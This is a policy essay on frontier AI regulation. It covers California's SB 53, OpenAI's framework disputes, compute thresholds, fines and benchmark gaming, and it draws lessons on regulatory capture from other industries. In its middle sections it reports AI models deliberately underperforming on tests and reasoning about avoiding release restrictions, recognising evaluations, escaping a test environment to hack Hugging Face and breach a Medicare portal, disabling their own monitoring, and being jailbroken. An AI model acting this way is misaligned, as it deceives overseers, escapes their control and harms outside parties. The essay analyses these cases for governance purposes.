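Under California's SB 53, a developer states in its framework how it will test for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. The attorney general can sue if the developer does something else, but the state does not decide how safe a model has to be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) calls this approach "trust but verify" and defends it, arguing that companies hold most of the expertise and that regulating too early could lock in rules that don't work.

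Because SB 53 holds developers to their own published frameworks, they have a reason to promise little. Suppose one company commits to outside testing of every model, while another says it will consider outside testing "where appropriate". If both release a model without outside testing, only the first has broken the law. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework has to cover, but a company can cover them vaguely.

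A developer can also change its promises without anyone's permission, though it has to publish a material change within 30 days and give a reason. Europe's law is stronger here because the Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they weaken their own frameworks.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of ignoring its own framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) described the case as a possible first test of SB 53.

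The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row sets out what the company will do when a model reaches "High" capability in cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as reaching that level. A simplified version of the row follows.

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
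| Risk | Cyberattacks become more numerous. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could get around OpenAI's own controls |
| Safeguards | Strong security; protection against misuse, for external release; protection against misalignment, for large-scale internal use |

Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Long-range autonomy means a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

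To guard against misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required some users to verify their identity. The Midas Project's complaint concerned safeguards against misalignment. The safeguards column requires these for any model with High cyber capability that OpenAI uses widely internally, and does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI answered in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had.

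OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The heading of the last column describes the safeguards as specific to the risks, and the risk that calls for protection against misalignment is the second one, which depends on autonomy. But a separate table in the framework already covers long-range autonomy, and under it OpenAI will require a report on safeguards against misalignment if a model has High capability in any of the main risk areas. The line in the cybersecurity row therefore adds very little on OpenAI's reading, whereas on the Midas Project's reading it extends the protection to models that are skilled at hacking but not yet autonomous. The text favours the Midas Project's reading, though the line may simply be redundant.

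Even under OpenAI's interpretation, someone has to decide whether the model is autonomous. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks without help. According to the system card, US government testers saw the new model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours.

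OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had High cyber capability, but assumed that it did because it could not rule this out. It could not properly measure the model's autonomy either, yet there it assumed that the model fell short. The company can reply that the model had passed every preliminary test for cyber capability but not those for autonomy. Still, the cautious assumption about autonomy would have required new safeguards inside the company, and OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring was not yet good enough to serve as one. The monitoring system checked the model's actions only after they had happened, so it could not prevent harm.

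Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, according to Nolan, and no case over the model has become public.

Apple looked for gaps in an injunction written by a judge, whereas OpenAI wrote the rules in question itself. On one reading it broke them, and it then explained what it had meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would help the Midas Project. They also tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the accused, which would help OpenAI. Until a court hears such a case, developers may be better off if they word their rules carelessly.

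### Two frameworks, one of them for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company now designates it as its framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for Europe's code of practice. OpenAI still uses the Preparedness Framework, but describes it as including practices that go beyond what the law requires (OpenAI, 2026).

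OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework both describe, in almost the same words, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The Preparedness Framework calls this level "Critical" and commits OpenAI to stop developing such a model until it has specified good enough safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework calls it Tier 3 and contains no commitment to stop development. In it, OpenAI says only that it will not release a model whose remaining risks are above acceptable levels, which it determines itself.

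OpenAI may therefore have moved one of its most demanding promises out of California's reach. The state could argue otherwise, since the new document says the two frameworks "together describe" the company's practices.

The Midas Project made a second accusation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the new framework sorts risks into three tiers in each of four areas, but that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

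For cybersecurity, the omission mostly affects labelling, because a model at the Critical level is by definition in Tier 3. The omission is more serious for loss of control, which OpenAI does not assess as a category under its Preparedness Framework. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI may have assigned a tier privately. It also states in its framework that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of those for loss of control are exploratory. But Brookings notes that SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments before releasing a model, and readers of OpenAI's reports could not tell what the company had concluded about loss of control.

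### What a computation threshold misses

Both SB 53 and the AI Act use the amount of computation in training to decide which models need the most scrutiny. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of adjustable values in the model that are active at once, and D the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion active values that learns from 30 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well above the European line and just below the Californian one. Another 12 percent of training would take it over.

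California counts later fine-tuning as well as the first training run, so a developer can't escape by splitting the work in two. But a model can become more capable in ways that add little or nothing to the count:

- It can spend longer working on each problem after training, or work in a team with copies of itself.
- A smaller model can learn from the answers of a larger one, which takes far less computation than learning the same skills from scratch.
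- Better methods can produce the same ability with less training. If the computation needed falls by two-thirds each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years.

These gaps matter mainly for newer companies that catch up cheaply, because the largest developers' best models will probably exceed any threshold a legislature has set. A newer company might also have less than $500 million in revenue, in which case California would not require it to have a framework even if its model exceeded the threshold.

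A computation threshold still has advantages over a test of what a model can do. A developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts, and can't lower that figure by preparing the model for a test. European officials can also add a capable model below the threshold to those the rules cover. In California, the Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year from 2027, according to the California Legislature, but can only recommend changes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) lists this among the law's main weaknesses.

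### Fines and revenue

OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025, or nearly $1.5 million an hour. California's largest fine for one violation equals about 40 minutes of that revenue, and New York's fine for a repeat offence equals about two hours. The European maximum would be about $390 million, or 11 days of revenue. For Google's parent company Alphabet, with revenue of roughly $400 billion, it would be about $12 billion.

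Suppose OpenAI had to delay a release by a week to finish a test that its framework required, and the delay cost it 2 percent of that week's revenue, or $5 million. A $1 million fine for skipping the test would not make the delay worthwhile, even if punishment were certain. Under Becker's condition, the fine has to grow as punishment becomes less likely.

The total could be larger if a court counted several violations, such as one for each model or each missing safeguard. A lawsuit would also bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents. The European fine is large enough to deter many breaches if the Commission is willing to impose something close to it.

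### Sending a special model to the test

Rules that depend on tests also assume that the tested model is the one people use. Meta's launch of its Llama 4 models in April 2025 showed how a company can get around this. Meta advertised second place on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That ranking belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta disclosed this in its announcement, but few readers noticed. The version people could download was different, and it came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

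LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, then reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Testing many variants can raise the top score even if nobody tunes anything. If 27 models are equally good and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. A company that publishes only that score can look better than a rival that submitted one model.

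No law governed the ranking, which measured popularity and had little to do with safety. But safety evaluators face the same problem when they test an early version of a model, because the released version may differ. It therefore matters that the outside testers of GPT-5.3-Codex worked with what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version".

A model may also behave differently in a test without instruction from its developer. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but recent AI models can often recognise an evaluation on their own. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on biology or chemistry questions, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its release.

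*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that this weakens any law based on disclosure. Making a company publish its methods works when the problem is secrecy, but a complete and honest test report is of little use if the model behaved differently because it was being tested. Rost was the only person rating the six kinds of AI oversight in the paper, and offers the result only as a hypothesis. But the concern applies directly to SB 53, because a developer could follow its framework exactly and still publish a wrong conclusion about its model.

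### Incidents that did not have to be reported

In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. SB 53's reporting rule seemed to be meant for exactly this kind of incident, but the state said the hack did not meet the law's threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

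This is because loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts only if the model uses it against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody can fall outside both categories.

OpenAI announced the incident anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By then the incident had already damaged the company's reputation, and a stricter reporting rule would make its competitors disclose their own incidents too.

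California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on November 16. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) lists the claims as public nuisance and breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older and more general than SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and misled the public about it. He wants the court to order changes and take away any profits from the practices he describes. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified.

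This gives some support to Dickinson's view that general laws can deal with AI. They let the state act where its specialised law did not, and seek much more than $1 million. But Bonta will have to persuade a court that developing AI models can be a public nuisance.

The Australian government had to wait much longer to learn that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

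The delay was at least nine weeks. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, it took more than four times as long to tell the government as California allows for a critical incident. If it found out only in September, its monitoring had missed an intrusion into a government system for months. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does nothing about late detection, and may even give companies a reason not to look for incidents.

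Neither American law would have helped Australia much. SB 53 reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a breach with minor effects probably would not have required a report. A developer can cause an incident in any country where its agents can reach a computer, but it must report promptly only to the few governments that require it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can learn more if they work inside a developer, and in late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed some to do so. Anthropic described its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

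| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Who chose them | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can | What falls within the scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over publication | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

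Anthropic gives METR more freedom, at least on paper. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI has invited a wider range of organisations, which makes it harder for one friendly evaluator to shape the overall assessment, but all four could miss a problem that lies outside every agreed scope. A delay can also matter as much as a redaction, because customers will already depend on a model if the report on it comes out three months after the model does.

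Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners. Like those examiners, someone working inside the company can read internal messages, ask the engineers questions, and notice when an official account leaves something out. The risks are also similar, since bank examiners who needed their hosts' goodwill often avoided confrontation.

METR has less power than a bank examiner. An examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot choose her or ask her to leave. Her agency can order the bank to change. METR cannot give Anthropic such orders, and it is inside the company because Anthropic invited it. Like the auditors in Gujarat, it might worry about whether it will be invited back. But METR can tell the public what it found, and this publicity is its main source of influence, while American law keeps most bank examination reports secret.

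Governments would need similar expertise to check the companies' claims themselves, and few people have it. *Trust but Verify* records that, after working on the guidance for SB 53, one of its writers joined the California office that receives incident reports and another went to Anthropic. A member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report.

### Evidence of good compliance

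OpenAI's conduct over GPT-5.3-Codex looks better outside the disputed row of the table. It applied its safeguards against misuse without proof that the model needed them. It gave early access to government testers in the United States and Britain, and hired testers to spend more than 3,500 hours trying to defeat one of its main safeguards. It then published the embarrassing results. The hired testers found six "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably got the model past the safeguard, and the British government testers found another in about 10 hours.

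OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable and released the model. SB 53 gave California no power to object, but anyone who disagreed with OpenAI could read its reasons. The Midas Project built both its complaints from documents OpenAI had published. Bonta's lawsuit also draws on the company's disclosures, including its report in October that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to disable their monitoring.

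The law didn't cause all of this. OpenAI was publishing system cards and giving governments early access before SB 53 took effect, and it might have continued without the law. The law's effect is clearer in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to satisfy California and the European Union. In it, the company committed to assessing the risk of losing control of its models, a category missing from the framework it had written for itself.

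## Which designs make outside rules harder to capture or evade

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, chose some of its inspections in dangerous industries by lottery. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces picked by the lottery with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Inspections reduced the number of injuries by 9.4 percent, though the true figure could be from about 2 to 18 percent, and reduced the cost of injuries by 26 percent.

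Choosing workplaces by lottery matters because inspectors often go where there has just been an accident. Injury rates tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not anyone visits, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspectors also often make firms keep fuller injury records, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous on paper. The researchers therefore counted workers' compensation claims instead.

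Injury claims had cost these employers about $25,000 a year on average, so a 26 percent cut would save each one about $33,000 over five years. Levine's higher estimate of $98,000 to $197,000 includes costs such as lost production, but it relies on executives' answers to an insurer's survey. The effect on employment was between a fall of 0.5 percent and a rise of 5.8 percent, which makes large job losses unlikely. The estimate for sales was much less precise and is consistent with a fall of 8 percent.

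A larger trial covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, all overseen by the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Arnold Ventures, which funded the trial, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that inspections reduced serious injuries by 4 percent, just short of statistical significance. This figure is probably too low, because OSHA later inspected 24 percent of the comparison workplaces. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, put the reduction at 9 percent, or 2.4 injuries per inspection over five years. They also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by better choosing which workplaces to inspect.

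Outside rules can therefore work, and the federal inspections cost only about $3,400 each. But the Californian firms averaged only about 34 employees. Firms that small can't rewrite the law or keep a regulator in court for years, so the results may not apply to organisations that can.

### Penalties that rise when a firm resists

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and become harsher only if a firm resists. In their example, persuasion is followed by a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and finally the loss of the firm's licence. They called this an enforcement pyramid because regulators would use the mild measures at the bottom most often. The intermediate penalties matter because a regulator that can only revoke licences cannot believably threaten to do so over a small breach.

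Suppose a plant has a leak that breaks the rules once a year and would cost $300,000 to fix. If every breach brings a $40,000 fine, the owner pays $200,000 over five years and leaves the leak alone. If the first fine is $10,000 and each later one is $100,000, ignoring the leak for five years would cost $410,000, so the owner fixes it, and the regulator collects less in fines than it would at the flat rate.

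American regulators do something similar under the Clean Air Act. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery where a wrongly closed valve caused a leak in 2011. Regulators labelled the refinery a "high priority violator" and doubled the fine when it had another small release in 2012. The refinery left that status in 2013, after investing in better pollution controls.

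Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated that pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if regulators stopped escalating penalties but collected the same total in fines. To keep pollution at its present level without escalation, regulators would have to collect about six times as much in fines. These estimates come from a model of how plants weigh their costs, not from an experiment, but the model draws on more than two million quarterly records.

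Escalation fails if firms expect the regulator to stop halfway, as prosecutors did with Boeing. A patient regulator can also be hard to tell from a captured one. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, Braithwaite and a colleague found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that firms may have cooperated because they feared those powers. But a captured agency would also rarely use its powers, and the study could not measure which agencies achieved their goals.

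### A public-interest group at the table

A regulator has to know the firms it deals with to escalate fairly. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that repeated meetings build trust but also make favours easier to arrange, because each side can slowly find out whether the other is corruptible. Moving inspectors between firms makes corruption harder, but it also disrupts honest cooperation.

Their solution, which they call tripartism, is to let a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with firms, and have the same power to sue or prosecute. Suppose the battery regulator privately agrees to let a manufacturer sell its remaining stock of a pack that failed the fire test. A consumer group with these rights would know about the failure, could object before the deal was final, and could go to court if the regulator went ahead.

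The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could help to enforce rules on the quality of cars, since they buy so many. A more familiar example is workplace safety, where most Australian states had moved by the early 1990s towards letting elected union representatives accompany inspectors and challenge a decision not to act.

A firm could try to win over the public interest group as well as the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite propose competition as a safeguard. Rival groups could see the same information and try to take the group's place, and its members could vote out a representative who became too friendly with the firm. This protection is weak if only one group can afford engineers and lawyers, so Ayres and Braithwaite also want public money for weaker groups.

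In their earlier article *Tripartism* (1991), Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as "purely theoretical". Critics doubt that the proposal would work widely. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that it underestimates the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and *Empowering Stakeholders* concludes that the conditions for success are hard to meet. For instance, a group may reject a good compromise because continuing the fight brings in donations.

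### Official consumer advocates

Governments can also pay someone to represent the public. According to Holburn and Vanden Bergh (2006), 31 American states created offices to advocate for utility customers in the 25 years after 1970. These offices have their own staff and argue before the commissions that set prices for services such as electricity.

There is better evidence for consumer advocates than for tripartism. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller found in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* that commissions in states with an advocate allowed electricity companies a return on their owners' investment 0.45 percentage points lower than in states without one. For a company with $1 billion of its owners' money invested, that is $4.5 million a year. Households also paid less relative to other customers.

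The states did not adopt advocates at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Returns can also fall so low that companies stop investing in power lines, and households may gain partly at the expense of businesses. Still, Law and Long found that restrictions on commissioners' later jobs had no effect on household electricity prices, so giving households an advocate may do more for them than trying to keep commissioners away from the industry.

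An advocate's office can also keep working after the public loses interest. Moss and Carpenter cite evidence that American mine-safety regulators become more aggressive after well-publicised disasters, but publicity fades.

The best-organised customers may take over consumer representation. In 2016, Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* reported that large industrial and commercial customers dominated it in Ontario, Canada. These customers also wanted cheap electricity, but they had no reason to ask for households to get a larger share of the savings.

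### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Employees often know about a violation long before a regulator does. In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm needs to keep only one agency quiet, but a reward for whistleblowers gives many more people a reason to talk. Suppose 20 engineers know that a battery failed its test. If the penalty would be $100 million and the first to report the failure would receive 10 percent, each engineer would need at least $10 million to stay silent, so paying all 20 would cost the firm at least twice the penalty.

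Two American laws work roughly this way. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the government and usually keeps 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in larger cases. After Congress strengthened the False Claims Act in 1986, Ayres and Braithwaite noted a "rash" of private cases, mostly against defence contractors.

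An increase in cases shows that people respond to whistleblower rewards, but it doesn't show that companies commit less fraud. Rewards can also encourage an employee who will receive a share of the penalty to wait for the violation to grow, though the law can reduce the reward if the employee delays. Companies can respond by telling fewer people about dangerous results, which makes honest safety work harder. Protection against dismissal matters too, because most reports never lead to a reward and an employee who reports may never work in the industry again.

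### Several regulators with overlapping powers

Letting more than one regulator investigate also makes silence more expensive for a firm to buy. Suppose a firm has $10 million at stake and would have to provide $6 million worth of favours to keep one agency quiet. If a second agency can discover the same facts, the firm would have to provide $12 million worth, which is more than it has at stake. Laffont and another economist, David Martimort, made a related argument in 1999, which Moss and Carpenter summarise. When each regulator has only part of the information, each has less to offer the firm, and collusion becomes more expensive.

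This argument assumes that the regulators understand what they find. The political scientist Nolan McCarty thinks that in complicated industries such as finance, even honest officials may lack the expertise to regulate well. If a government has 20 engineers who understand batteries and splits them between two agencies, each agency may rely more on the manufacturers' expertise than a single agency would.

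Giving two agencies authority over the same firm is different from letting the firm choose between them. When American banks could pick their regulator by changing their legal form, agencies had a reason to compete for them by being lenient. A firm can't escape one agency by choosing the other if both can act against it. Volkswagen, for instance, had to answer to both the EPA and California's air regulator. But two regulators can still miss a problem if each assumes the other is dealing with it, and duplicate paperwork burdens small firms most.

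### Experts who do not depend on the industry

A regulator with its own experts can check what firms tell it. The legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, cited by Moss and Carpenter, compared three American public health agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, with the bureau that regulates gun dealers. The health agencies had built their own scientific expertise and were more independent of the industries they regulated. This is consistent with the idea that expertise protects against capture, but gun dealers also have unusually strong political allies, so the bureau might have been weak however many scientists it had.

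Some agencies bring in academics to review their data, or appoint an official to argue against the prevailing view. But academics may also need the industry's money, data or goodwill. Government experts need a career that doesn't depend on a later job in industry, so McCarty wants regulators to offer better training and promotion. This addresses the same problem as a ban on later industry jobs, without driving away people who want a good career.

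Independent funding is hard to arrange. An agency funded by fees has a reason to please the firms that pay them, especially if those firms can move to another regulator. If the legislature votes on the agency's budget every year, the agency has a reason to please politicians, whom the same firms may be lobbying. A fixed levy set by law for several years would weaken both pressures, but it would also protect an agency that was doing a bad job.

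Even a well-funded agency can change direction when the government changes. Ayres and Braithwaite report that by 1982, early in Ronald Reagan's presidency, enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. After a public backlash, they had risen to 30 percent above that peak by 1984.

### Why outside rules need people inside

Even an expert regulator cannot write instructions for every factory. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer examined rules that require each firm to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, and check that the controls work. A food company, for example, must work out where bacteria could enter its production process. Coglianese and Lazer thought this approach was most useful when firms differ a lot and a regulator can't easily measure the harm.

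Some companies go further with integrity programmes, which teach employees what is illegal and also try to make them want to do the right thing. A company might promote managers who raise problems early, or refuse a bonus to one who met a deadline by skipping a test. The law can also put duties on directors. Since a 1996 decision, courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them.

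The argument for commitment inside an organisation is that outsiders arrive too late. An engineer can object to a dangerous design before an inspector has anything to see. Commitment also helps when the wording of a rule doesn't settle what to do. Apple's staff studied an injunction to find the least they could offer developers, but people who wanted the injunction to succeed could have used the same knowledge to make outside links work. A court can consider a company's purpose afterwards, but by then the company may have benefited for months.

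It is hard to measure whether such commitment makes firms safer, because careful firms are more likely to volunteer. OSHA runs a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below their industry's average, but, as Levine told Congress, a firm needs a below-average rate to join and stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. Some firms will have fewer injuries two years later by chance, and only those can join, so the members will look safer than before.

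### Promises that nobody outside can enforce

The usual reply is that companies break internal commitments when keeping them becomes expensive. A safety manager can ask for a delay, but a chief executive who is losing customers to a rival can overrule her. The Boeing employees who acted for the regulator had formal responsibility for safety, but many still felt undue pressure.

Directors' duties do not solve this by themselves. Shareholders usually have to bring the case, and they may have profited from the decision that endangered someone else. The standard is also low, because directors can meet it with a genuine effort that fails.

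People inside a firm and officials outside it can strengthen each other. Braithwaite often saw safety directors at coal mines take an inspector aside and point out a problem that head office had refused to pay to fix. They explained that the company would find the money if the inspector insisted. The inspector would not have known where to look without their help.

Ayres and Braithwaite describe a method they call enforced self-regulation. A firm writes rules that suit its own business, a public body approves them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. *Regulatory Theory* notes that business contributes to the system but the state keeps a central role in setting standards, monitoring and enforcement. The approval step is the weak point, because an official who doesn't understand the business may approve whatever the firm proposes, and one who is friendly to the firm may do so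 deliberately.

AI developers' own promises show why approval matters. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic's earlier safety policies included commitments to pause or halt development under certain conditions, and that a 2026 rewrite replaced them with safety roadmaps and risk reports. This does not prove that Anthropic gave in to commercial pressure, since a careful company can reasonably believe that pausing alone would only let less careful rivals overtake it. But that concern is a reason for a rule that binds the rivals too, because one company can't commit the others to pausing.

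### What carries over to frontier developers

Frontier developers already face parts of several of these remedies.

| Remedy | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating penalties | The European Union can demand documents, impose large fines and order a model's withdrawal | Fines under California's SB 53 stop at $1 million per violation |
| Public-interest group | Watchdogs can read published frameworks and test reports | Access to unpublished results, and the power to enforce SB 53 |
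| Whistleblower scheme | SB 53 protects some safety staff | A reward, and protection under SB 53 for other staff |
| Overlapping regulators | California, New York and the European Union have separate laws | Security against a federal law that overrides the states |
| Enforced self-regulation | Developers must publish safety frameworks and follow them | Official approval of what the frameworks promise |

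Whistleblower schemes should carry over to AI most easily, because they depend on what employees know and not on a test for dangerous AI. But the reward would need a basis other than a percentage of the fine, since even 30 percent of California's largest fine would be only $300,000, which may be far less than an employee's shares in the company are worth. A government could instead pay a fixed sum for information that reveals a serious hidden risk.

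Gujarat's system of independently paid and assigned auditors would also be fairly easy to copy. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). But a public body may also need to choose the auditors, and the evaluators whom developers now invite to work inside their companies.

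Tripartism is harder to apply to AI developers. A group with full access to a developer's records might learn how to defeat its safeguards or use its models to build a weapon. A government could limit access to people with security clearance, but rival groups would then find it hard to tell whether the chosen group had become too friendly with the company. Consumer advocates would also find it harder to represent people at risk from AI than electricity customers. Electricity customers know what they pay and want to pay less, whereas the people most at risk from an AI model may never use it and may disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

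None of these remedies has been tested in frontier AI as well as inspections were in the Californian study. That study covered hundreds of firms, and injuries were frequent and recorded by somebody else. There are only a few frontier developers, and catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether a remedy works. Researchers could still randomise something smaller, such as which of a developer's safety tests an outsider repeats without warning. If developers reported results more accurately when they expected a repeat, that would be useful evidence, though it would not show that their models had become safer.

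### An expert agency and more staff for Congress

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government showed it could act quickly, but outsiders could not easily judge why it acted or what the companies offered in return.

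Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert agency instead. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, and also deal with competition and data protection. A broad agency might be harder for one industry to capture because more interests would compete for its attention. But Google, for example, has a large business in most of the markets the agency would cover, so it might try to influence the agency on every issue.

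Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal laws under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. If an AI version had no public agency above it, nobody could take back the power delegated to it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, so the industry disagrees even on this milder plan.

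Congress also needs people who can judge what companies and agencies tell it. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) proposes rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave legislators independent advice on technology from 1974 until Congress closed it in 1995. Moran says that six large technology companies now employ more than 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. An office with fewer people could still be useful, since one good engineer can show that a lobbyist's claim is false. But such an office is vulnerable, as the 1995 closure shows, because the legislators who receive its unwelcome advice also control its budget.

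### Supervision modelled on banking

Mehta proposes a system based on Basel III, the successor to the Basel II banking rules. Just as riskier banks need more capital, developers with riskier models would need stronger safeguards, such as more testing or tighter limits on the model's access to other computers. The system would start with models that developers use internally, because most existing rules apply only when a company releases a model. It would also check for problems that several companies share, such as a method that defeats all their safeguards.

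One of Mehta's measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = C × A × R

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) is C × A × R, where C is the computation used in training, A is how independently the model can act, and R is how many systems and people it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1. A model with A at 0.8 and R at 0.5 would score 0.4C. If its developer persuaded the assessor that A was only 0.4, the score would halve and the developer might need fewer safeguards.

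Another measure counts the hours experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, but gives less weight to testers who lack independence or access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers with only ordinary access would count as 200. That would stop a company from getting full credit for a long but superficial test. A company could still get credit for many hours of repetitive work, so Mehta would also discount overlapping tests.

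German banks have already shown how firms can exploit such measures, since their own models underestimated the risk of their loans. Under the latest Basel rules, the risk total a bank calculates with its own models can't fall below 72.5 percent of the figure from a standard method. Mehta wants a similar floor for AI, with standard tables for A and R and outside audits of the scores. If the standard method gave a model a score of 100 and its developer claimed 40, a floor at the same level would raise the developer's figure to 72.5.

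The comparison with banking has serious limits, most of which Mehta admits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but there is no agreed way to measure how independently a model can act. A central bank can lend money in a crisis, but no public body can easily undo the harm from a dangerous model that has spread. The government might also use the reports to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes, so Mehta would limit by law how officials could use the information and require the legislature to renew the system periodically.

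Nobody has tried the system yet. Mehta would begin with a voluntary pilot and exercises that simulate events such as the theft of a model. These could show whether warnings reach the right people in time, but would reveal much less about whether a developer would report honestly when a bad score could delay its most valuable product.
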